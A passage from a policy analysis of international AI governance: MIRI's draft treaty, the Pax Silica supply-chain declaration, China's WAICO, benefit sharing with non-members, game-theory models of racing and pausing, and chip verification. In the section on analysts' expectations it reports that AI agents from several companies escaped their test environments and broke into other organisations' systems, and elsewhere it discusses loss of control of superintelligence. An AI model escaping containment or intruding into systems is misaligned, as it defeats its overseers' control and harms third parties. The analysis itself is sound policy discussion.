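The draft also allows measures much harsher than refusing to trade. According to MIRI's *Summary*, parties could respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions, visa bans and, in extreme cases, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Except in emergencies, they would have to exhaust the alternatives before using force. They would also have to explain their reasons publicly, minimise other harm and stop once the dangerous work stopped.

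Since a treaty can't take away the rights of a state outside it, an attack on E would still need a justification under the United Nations Charter, such as self-defence or Security Council authorisation. The draft has the Executive Council review whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, but the council's initial members are the two states most able to carry one out. The council acts by consensus, so each could presumably block a finding against itself.

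Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They expect support to grow if leaders come to share their view of the danger, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as secure communication channels and limited exchanges of information. By Nordhaus's logic, the treaty depends on leaders changing their view, because a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant would consider the loss of chips minor by comparison.

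### The San Francisco Declaration

The clearest recent example of an AI club is Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy and chips. It is unrelated to limiting AI development. According to VOA, the State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries, and that it didn't mean to isolate anyone.

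On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. It describes two things the signatories want to protect:

- sensitive technologies, including the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains
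- critical infrastructure, including ports, communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them

The participants call protecting these a "shared endeavor" and stress cooperation in enforcing their own rules against "undue access, influence, or control". They also propose five working groups, which would cover policies that favour innovation, AI adoption in important sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure logistics hubs, and AI security and resilience.

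The declaration has no national schedules, deadlines or procedure for settling disputes. It also does not promise any member a particular number of chips or the use of any model. Its preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but leaves members to arrange that access.

It also doesn't list goods that members must withhold from outsiders. It refers to "hostile actors" who might gain a military advantage or undue economic leverage, but doesn't name China. Members withhold goods under national law, such as the US Commerce Department's November rule on chips in third countries.

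China objected the next day. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and opposed "forming exclusive groupings", according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026). She avoided saying whether Xi would raise the declaration with Trump and said only that the two sides were in communication about their meeting.

A supply-chain pact and a safety agreement can restrict the same chips for different reasons. A signatory could let its laboratories release untested models without breaching the supply-chain declaration. Passing every safety test would also not give a Chinese laboratory the right to buy chips. The restrictions may slow China down, but they give it no reason to adopt safer practices, because doing so would not lift them.

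The pact could still become useful for safety. Its members already plan to cooperate on enforcement, and a working registry of chips would serve safety as well as the pact's current purpose. They could later make access conditional on testing before release, much as Belfield would build on export controls. American policy does not currently aim for this. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026), a Greek report on the campaign to bring the EU into Pax Silica, says that Jacob Helberg, the American official leading the initiative, criticised the EU's AI Act as an innovation killer.

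### Rival blocs and excluded states

Exclusion may lead outsiders to form their own club. On 16 July 2026, China hosted the signing ceremony in Shanghai for the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan and Laos. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to China's Foreign Ministry (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). A state that the United States excludes can therefore seek help from China, so it loses less by being left out.

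The two sides still overlap. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, but both also belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies with which China has promised to develop an AI cooperation centre. This overlap may not last, given claims that Washington would ask partners not to join conflicting AI mechanisms. China responded to those claims by again rejecting the division of countries into camps, according to 24 Chasa's Bulgarian report *Китай се противопоставя на блоковата конфронтация в областта на изкуствения интелект*.

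Defenders of a safety club can reply that its membership need not be limited to allies. MIRI's draft puts China on the Executive Council from the start, and Belfield would let any state buy chips once it met the standards. The reply is convincing only if members would really sell to a rival that qualified, because otherwise exclusion penalizes the rival without giving it a reason to meet the standards. Trump's remarks in September suggest that the United States would not sell.

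States can also resent a club whose rules they had no part in writing. Belfield concedes that his agreement would draw the criticism often made of the NPT, that it unfairly divides states allowed to have a dangerous technology from those that are not. He expects large chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to object if they lose access.

His agreement is less unequal than the NPT in one respect. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and has no procedure for admitting a sixth, whereas any state could qualify for advanced chips by regulating its laboratories. MIRI's training limits would bind the United States and China as well as everyone else. But American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs in France or India, and neither France nor India would initially have a seat on the council. Under the draft, only the council's existing members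 could expand it.

### What joining costs smaller states

A small state might have to pass laws, hire inspectors and keep registers even if it did not intend to build frontier AI. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is roughly the computing power of a well-funded university laboratory, so one university in State D could trigger these duties. D would also have to notify the coalition's technical body at least 14 days before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and wait for approval.

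The draft does spare D some of the expense, because only Executive Council members would pay the coalition's regular budget. An agreement could also let states with very few advanced chips share a regional regulator or file a simple declaration that others could check. The Montreal Protocol's fund suggests that this kind of help can matter as much as the threat of exclusion.

The loss of independence is harder to offset with money. EU governments at first refused to let the European Commission open talks on joining Pax Silica, InfoCom reported in March. The EU joined in June with Germany and the Netherlands, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. But the EU did not sign the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026)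 reported that member states worried about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a Spanish opinion article, is harsher and calls the EU's membership a form of vassalage to Washington. The term seems exaggerated, since the same article describes the founding declaration as non-binding. Still, a country that organises its data centres around American chips will find it hard to refuse new conditions, even though the declaration talks of reducing dependence. A treaty with fixed conditions and an independent certifier would protect small members better than a loose partnership whose strongest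 member can change the terms.

### Conflict with trade rules

Trade limits on non-members could also be challenged under the WTO's MFN clauses and its general rule against banning imports or exports. Nordhaus accepted that the tariffs he proposed would need changes to trade law, including a rule against retaliation. WTO members have struggled to adopt even agreements that impose nothing on states outside them, so they seem unlikely to adopt an amendment allowing penalties against such states.

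A WTO dispute over shrimp suggests that a certification requirement could be lawful under trade rules. An American law banned shrimp imports from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles during fishing. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a law could fall within the GATT's exception for conserving natural resources, but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly. In 2001 it accepted the ban after the United States had tried to negotiate with other countries and given them more flexibility in how they protected turtles.

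AI certifiers could copy this approach by accepting different forms of oversight that achieve similar safety and by giving every state a fair chance to qualify. They would have to rely on a different exception, perhaps the one for protecting human life and health, and show that the restriction was necessary. The essential-security defence for chip controls becomes less convincing if a government also sells the same chips to countries that do no testing.

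No government has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on non-parties. Every country eventually joined, so few were left to object. An AI agreement would face its greatest legal risk in its early years, when it had few members and had the greatest need for restrictions to attract others.

### How long the leverage would last

All these chip-based designs depend on a supply chain that few countries control. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips used for AI, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many stages of the chain. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on nuclear suppliers' control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

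A club therefore needs Taiwan and the Netherlands, neither of which was among the ten signatories in San Francisco. Taiwan's disputed status makes joining a treaty with China difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections without formally signing, as it does with nuclear safeguards. Another model is the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply in practice.

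Excluded states will also look for ways around the controls. They can smuggle chips, make their own, or find training methods that need fewer chips. In 2024 Belfield replied that current controls create the same incentives, that smuggling was relatively small, and that excluded states were years if not decades away from an independent supply chain. But an agreement meant to last for decades, as MIRI's might have to, could still be in force when those states have built one.

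Better algorithms are a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²². Sixteen H100s could then train it in a week without exceeding the draft's limit on undeclared chips.

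This is why the draft also restricts research on more efficient training and lets the technical body lower the thresholds. Research is much harder to monitor than factories, although Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would have to interview some of them and protect whistleblowers, and non-parties would have no duty to allow the interviews. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would be much less compelling if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train them across many scattered sites.

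## Benefits shared with every state

Some governments and researchers want the states that lead in AI to share certain benefits with every state, including those that never join an agreement, because withholding these benefits protects hardly anyone. Denying State D a medical model, for example, would deprive its patients of a useful service without restraining any laboratory, since D has none. Chips are different, because withholding them from State E can stop it from training a dangerous model.

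### The case for including outsiders

If a laboratory in A loses control of a system, or its model helps someone make a pathogen, the harm can reach D, whose government had no part in the decision to build the model. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, object that a small number of people in a few AI companies are making choices that could affect everyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. A share of the benefits wouldn't give D a say in these decisions, and D might reasonably want both, but it would partly compensate D for a risk it didn't choose.

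Many governments also can't afford to take part. They need lawyers who can follow the talks for years, even before they start paying to comply. A poor state may support a treaty's aims but stay out because it lacks the staff. A rule that limits benefits to members would treat that state the same as one that stayed out to avoid the safety tests.

The leading states need cooperation from the others. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that the United States had to work with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict chip exports to China. Smugglers can route chips through many more countries, and a developer who wants to avoid the rules can look for any country with spare electricity. A government that had no say in an agreement and gets nothing from it has little reason to help enforce it.

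The case is weaker where companies already sell what D needs. In January 2025 OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states from ChatGPT, along with parts of Ukraine. In many poor countries the more basic obstacle is internet access. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. In one study of the region, 47% of city dwellers were online, against 12% of people in the countryside. A clinic without a connection can't use a free login, so a donor might do more for D by paying for cables and phone masts than by negotiating over models.

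### Why a leading state might share

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing into three groups. The first is economic growth in poorer countries, where most of the world's nearly 700 million extremely poor people live. AI could help these countries, but it could also cheaply do the labour-intensive work that many of their economies depend on. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical and includes winning allies, opening markets and reducing shared dangers.

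These motives lead to different programmes. Suppose D's farmers need an app that diagnoses crop disease. A donor interested in growth would pay whoever could build it fastest, while one interested in self-determination would train engineers in D to build it, which would take longer. A government seeking influence might offer the app free if D ran it on that government's favoured cloud service. Dennis and colleagues warn that such exclusive arrangements can undermine the independence that other supporters of sharing want for D.

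Self-interest can lead a state to share useful data and tools. The United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data on objects in space because it wants to prevent satellite collisions. States could have a similar reason to share AI tools that defend computer networks or detect disease outbreaks, since an attack or epidemic that one state stops early may never reach the state that shared the tool.

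Sharing might also calm the race to build frontier AI. If E trusts that it will receive some of the gains, it has less reason to pursue a risky programme of its own. But Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology can intensify the race. It narrows the gap between leader and follower, so a state that had given up may decide it now has a chance of winning. Money or finished services therefore seem safer to share with a potential rival than chips or training methods.

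### Compute, models and money

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that a leading state or its companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the proceeds. Among the resources, they focus most on computing power (compute).

| | What State D might receive | Who might provide it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Chips, or time on chips in someone else's data centre | Governments, development banks, cloud companies | High cost, and D could train models that the parties had agreed not to train |
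| **Access to models** | An app, a connection to a model on foreign servers, or a copy of the model | AI companies, perhaps with government subsidies | Misuse, and dependence on the provider |
| **Revenue** | Cash, company shares or grants from a fund | Companies out of profits, governments out of taxes | Shareholders or taxpayers have to give up the money |

Compute is the most flexible of these because D could use it to train a model, adapt an existing one or run a hospital service. It is also expensive. The compute for GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million and Google spent $191 million on Gemini Ultra's, and newer models have long since overtaken both models. States could share the expense through a common pool, as European governments do for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or they could subsidise particular developers.

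Subsidising cloud computing would usually suit both sides better than sending chips. D avoids a large investment in hardware that soon becomes outdated, and the provider can increase, reduce or end the supply. Experienced developers could rent machines without software set up, while others could use a ready-made service. But existing public computing schemes, in the United States, Britain and the European Union, mainly serve researchers in rich countries. Helping D build its own chip industry would be even harder. Dennis and colleagues think poorer countries have better prospects in packaging chips or running data centres.

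D would also need people who can use the machines. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. If D trains engineers but has no jobs for them, they may leave to work in A's laboratories. Data is easier to share. For example, the Aya project, run by the company Cohere, collected material in dozens of under-represented languages and made it public, which helps developers build systems for people whom English-centred models serve badly.

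Much depends on who holds a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A company can keep them on its own servers and let D's hospitals send requests through an application programming interface (API), a connection between two pieces of software. The company can then monitor use and cut off anyone who misuses the model. If it publishes the weights instead, D can run the model without asking permission, adapt it to local languages and keep patient records at home. But anyone else can download and run the model too, including people who want to strip out its safeguards, and the company can't recall it.

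Money doesn't directly spread any capability, and D can spend it on whatever it lacks most. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention the proposed Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate all profits above some very high level, such as 1% of world economic output. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so at that threshold a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed roughly $1 trillion, which no company has come near. They argue that companies are more likely to accept and honour such a promise if they make it before the gains arrive. The claim about accepting it is convincing, because a promise about hypothetical money costs little today, but the claim about honouring it is less convincing, since a company has most reason to look for a way out once the money is real.

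### One convention for benefits, risks and decisions

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, a single treaty that would cover both benefit sharing and safety. They wrote the proposal for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The proposed convention is unrelated to the Council of Europe's convention, which has a similar name.

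Its main text would commit governments to three objectives: sharing AI's global benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about questions that affect everyone, such as whether to build systems far more capable than humans. Treaties on particular subjects, called protocols, would follow, as happened with the ozone agreements.

The proposal identifies three failures that markets probably won't correct. Many people lack access to AI tools. Nobody has enough incentive to use AI for global public goods, such as vaccines or green technologies, because the benefits go mostly to people other than those who pay for them. And a large part of the income may go to the few organisations that control the best systems. Governments could respond with a protocol for each failure.

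Cass-Beggs and colleagues would nevertheless give priority to a protocol on safety and security. It could sort AI into four levels of risk:

- Low-risk AI would need no coordinated international regulation.
- Developers of higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards.
- Very high-risk AI would be legal only inside a joint international laboratory.
- AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity would be illegal until developers had sufficient safety measures.

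A council would make the political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and there would be a procedure for settling disputes. A core group of states could start the system, but the rules should eventually apply to every country.

Putting safety first makes sense if the danger is close, but it weakens the bargain for D. D might accept the convention to gain access and income, then find that the only finished protocol restricted what its laboratories may do. Negotiators could guard against this by having the safety protocol and a first protocol on access take effect on the same day, but the safety rules would then have to wait for the access protocol, which is harder to negotiate.

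If only the joint laboratory could run the most powerful models, its members would control the most valuable benefits as well as the worst risks. Before signing, a state outside the core group would want to know whether the laboratory's discoveries would belong to the members or to everyone.

### China's position and its new organisation

China presents its AI diplomacy as a way of sharing with other countries. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reports that Premier Li Qiang announced plans for an international cooperation body in July 2025 and said China was willing to share its advances with other countries, particularly developing ones. A year later, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. According to the official summary of his speech,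 China has remained committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI".

Besides the 5,000 training places for developing countries, Xi promised AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Capacity's *President Xi calls for AI cooperation* reports that China would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-based weather-warning system. The training offer is small, at about eight places per country a year when spread over five years and roughly 130 developing countries. The weather warnings may matter more because they are hard to misuse and a country can benefit from them without building anything of its own.

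Li's plan led to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives. The ministry's announcement gives no figure for the compute or models that any member would receive.

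Membership has grown since 29 states signed in July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). He said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

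It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. Russia's government accepted it in a decree that the broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

At the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable and non-discriminatory access to AI models and computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China would struggle to provide advanced chips, because American export controls restrict its own supply. It could share models much more easily, and Li promised in 2025 to promote open-source AI.

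China says the organisation is open to everyone. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The United States seems very unlikely to sign while it is recruiting for Pax Silica.

### Duties, programmes and conditional offers

Xi's training places are a voluntary programme, as was the $100 million that the United States pledged for AI in developing countries through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. The donor decides how much to offer and to whom, and can stop when its budget or government changes. Such a programme can start within months because nobody has to negotiate a treaty, but a state that loses its place has no legal grounds to complain.

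A treaty could instead oblige its parties to provide benefits to non-parties. If the text shows that the parties mean to give D a right, D can normally claim it without joining. Such a right matters most for benefits that D has to plan around, because a health ministry won't retrain its doctors to use a diagnostic model that might become unavailable next year. But governments are reluctant to make open-ended promises to states that owe them nothing, so a duty is most realistic for benefits that are easy to provide, such as incident warnings.

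Conditional access is often easier to agree. Suppose A offers its medical model to any state that accepts four security rules:

1. Only hospitals on an agreed list may use the model.
2. Each member of staff has a personal login.
3. Nobody may resell access or pass it on.
4. The health ministry reports any stolen login within 24 hours.

D needs a competent IT office, which A could help pay for. It doesn't have to join A's treaty, change its foreign policy or give up plans for its own AI industry.

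The rules are light because each one protects against misuse of this particular model. Requiring D to build no competing models, or to buy all its cloud computing from A's companies, would instead give A a commercial advantage. Requiring D to vote with A at the United Nations would even more clearly serve A's interests rather than prevent misuse.

A's duty to deliver once D has complied depends on how A made the offer. If A wrote it into a treaty, as in the clause for warnings and test summaries sketched earlier, D can gain a right to the service by complying. But A may still withdraw a service it merely announced, even after D has met every condition.

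### Dangerous capabilities, dependence and market share

The most serious objection is that sharing could help people who want to do harm. A model that helps D's scientists design a vaccine might help someone else in D design a pathogen, and D may have fewer police and weaker computer security than A. This objection makes it hard to defend publishing the weights of the most capable models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

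A can respond by giving D access to a model without its weights, and can introduce that access in stages. D's hospitals might begin with an assistant that answers only clinical questions. If a year passes without a serious breach, D's software companies could build products on a general model whose safeguards stay in place. Later, approved researchers could adapt the model to local languages on A's servers. At each stage, A would learn how well D controls its users before offering anything more dangerous, and it could return to the previous stage if something went wrong.

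Staged access does not stop someone with a stolen login from querying the model, or a determined developer from training an imitation on its answers. It also achieves little if a company in another country publishes the weights of a comparable model. Even then, A may prefer that D's hospitals use a service with working safeguards.

The concern about dependence is harder to answer, because A could use the same switch that stops a criminal to punish D in an unrelated dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits could be worse off after losing them than if it had never received them. They also cite the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, where restrictive intellectual-property terms made it hard for recipients to adapt green technologies to local needs.

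D can reduce this danger without holding the weights of a frontier model. The agreement could list the only permitted grounds for suspension, require six months' notice except in emergencies, and send disputes to an independent panel. D could also keep a smaller open-weight model on its own machines for essential services. It would perform worse than the frontier model, but a hospital could keep working during a dispute.

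Sharing can also be a way to win customers. The German broadcaster DW cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the real contest between the United States and China is over whose AI technology the Global South adopts. He thinks China has a significant advantage because its products cost less and companies such as Huawei have already built much of the digital infrastructure. American companies are competing there too. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital initiative in Kenya that includes an innovation lab for local entrepreneurs and will presumably also bring the two companies business.

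Help given for commercial reasons can still be valuable. A company that hopes to sell to D for twenty years has a better reason to keep a service running than a ministry whose aid budget changes every spring. The rivalry also gives D some bargaining power, if it can still change supplier. Before accepting a free service, D's government would do well to insist on the right to export all its data in a format that a competitor's system can read.

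## Why leading states may refuse to bind themselves

Negotiated schedules, clubs and shared benefits all depend on promises from the states that lead in frontier AI. In autumn 2026 the United States, the current leader, rejected international control of AI. A government in its position has serious reasons not to bind itself.

Suppose State A's laboratories are seven months ahead of State B's, roughly Finke's estimate of the American lead over China. If A agrees to limit training, it gives up an existing advantage to avoid a disaster that might never happen. B promises the same limit, but A can't search every warehouse in B, and a hidden training run could last for months before anyone noticed. Even if B keeps its word, State E, which never signed, can buy chips, hire engineers and overtake both of them while they keep to the limit.

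A leading state might also be unable to recover from a single successful deception. A government can respond to a broken tariff promise by raising its own tariffs, but if a rival turned a secret lead in AI into military dominance, the leading state might have no effective way to respond.

Companies add to the pressure. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, writes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that laboratories compete for users and investors, so even those that recognise the risks do not want to slow down alone. He adds that governments see AI as an instrument of national power and do not want to restrain their own laboratories unless other governments do the same.

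This case is much weaker against promises of access. A loses almost nothing by warning B about an escaped AI system.

### The American position

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth" of AI, which he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all", said the United States led China "by a lot", and treated AI as a race with one winner.

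Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated the message to the Security Council the next day. He saw no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with "new global governance structures", according to Anews' *US totally rejects any attempt to control superintelligence* (2026), and he advised each country to regulate AI for its own people.

Kratsios objected above all to a global regulator. A treaty of national schedules doesn't need one, because each government would write its own promises into its own law. This partly answers the complaint about sovereignty. It doesn't answer Trump's complaint about growth, because a schedule that delays an American model would hold back growth as much as a global rule would.

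The American position is unusual. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi's view. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. But China risks less by taking this position, because a limit on frontier training would hold back the leader most, and approving of oversight does not commit it to admitting inspectors.

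In Shenzhen in November, Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", according to VOA. The dialogue with China is consistent with that position. Before the trip, Bessent said that neither side should have illusions about their differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Even the planned exchange of test methods could be awkward, because the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

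### What analysts expect instead

Reddy expects the American and Chinese governments to cooperate without limiting what their laboratories build. He thinks the most feasible step is for them to warn each other about incidents, because both fear the same accident. AI agents from several leading companies have already escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. If such an agent attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake it for an American military operation, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation.

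Reddy next suggests shared methods for evaluating models. The two governments could agree on how to check that a test environment is sealed, how much hacking ability is too much, and which incidents a laboratory must report. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September, supports cooperation on evaluation. Reddy also suggests identity checks for anyone who uses a model with strong hacking abilities, though these would not work for open-weight models.

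All of these steps leave both states free to keep racing, which largely explains why they are feasible.

### Models in which a leader gains by joining

Several researchers have used game theory to examine whether a self-interested leader really has to refuse.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A state that pauses takes every precaution. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which ruins both states. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner takes. Loss of control is worth −C, where C can be much larger than 1.

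Take two equally capable states, a winner who takes everything, and little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. With those inputs, the model's formulas give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

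A treaty would help most in the middle range, where both governments want the pause but need a reason to trust each other.

The results for unequal states give the sceptics less support. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states followed the same policy. It has so little to gain from extra speed that it would match its rival's pause at any value of C. The state that is behind would match a pause only if C exceeded about 3.7, because racing offers its best chance of catching up.

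Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control of AI as high. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This evidence is now weaker for the United States, the country that matters most. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, lists the executive order as revoked, and Trump's remarks suggest that he would put that cost very low. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government with that belief races. Their paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the model gives states no way to cheat in secret.

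Cheating is central to the model that Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use to examine whether an agreement would be stable. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If one state cheats, the other eventually finds out and an open race follows. A state does better by keeping the agreement when:

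value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after cheating < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state gains from cheating only when its chance of winning is above about 74%.

Aarne and Petrie apply the same test to the decision to join, and conclude that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race may gain by joining. At their sample values, however, racing is worth 1.08 (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8), compared with 1 for joining. Joining is better only if the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%, or above 37.5% if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5. They accept that winning could be worth anywhere from 2 to 10 to a state that always wants more territory and resources. They also concede that governments would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI, which makes racing more attractive than their model suggests.

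They add that a follower could offer concessions to bring the leader in. National schedules suit this well because B could, for example, accept more inspections than A, which a uniform rule would not allow.

### How long a pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the time available to respond to cheating shrinks during the agreement. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would have fewer new ideas to copy as the gap closed, so it would need 12 months to catch up.

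Gan then supposes that both states stop work on more capable models while computing power keeps doubling every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and needs less time to close it.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Would both states still pay for enough monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
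| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | No |

Monitoring has to deter cheating without costing more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, each state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. A cheater caught in time gets only the 1.0 from the race. Inspectors therefore need a 32% chance of catching it in time, which brings the average payoff from cheating down to about 2.5 (68% of 3.2 plus 32% of 1.0), the same as complying. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, and faster inspection costs more. After 18.9 months, the cost exceeds what either state gains from cooperating.

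Deterrence at this level leaves little margin for error, because a government that misjudged its interests and cheated would succeed about two times in three.

The limit is sensitive to the assumptions. At half the monitoring cost, cooperation could last until month 31.8, and at double the cost it could never begin. If a state needed two months to restart its own research after discovering cheating, the limit would fall to month 10.9. If the follower matched the leader's safety research and inspectors verified it, the limit would rise to month 25.5. Close rivals have less time to cooperate. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, though still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the standard monitoring cost.

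Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The other main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calculates that a race in that scenario carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. With risks that high, cooperation in the game works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower overtake it, and a cheater would know this.

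In these models, whether a government refuses to join depends on what it believes about the danger and its chances of detecting cheating, not just on whether it has a lead. The models don't show that the United States would gain by joining.

### Which promises other states could check

Chip counts are the easiest to check, because the factories that make advanced chips are in only a few places. Aarne and Petrie propose combining a chip registry like Belfield's with security hardware on the chips and representatives of each major bloc stationed at the factories. Inspectors would examine one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Intelligence agencies would look for secret factories and stockpiles, as they do with nuclear programmes.

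An accurate chip count becomes less informative as technology improves. Inspectors might confirm that B has exactly the chips it declared without knowing how capable a model those chips could now train. In Gan's example, growth in declared computing power alone more than halves the catch-up time within two years. A treaty that counts chips may therefore also need to cap them.

Data-centre inspectors can count machines and measure their electricity use, but it is much harder for them to tell a banned training run from ordinary work. Aarne and Petrie propose putting a tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip that can prove what the chip has done. If two states didn't trust each other's designs, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock when the processors' outputs disagreed.

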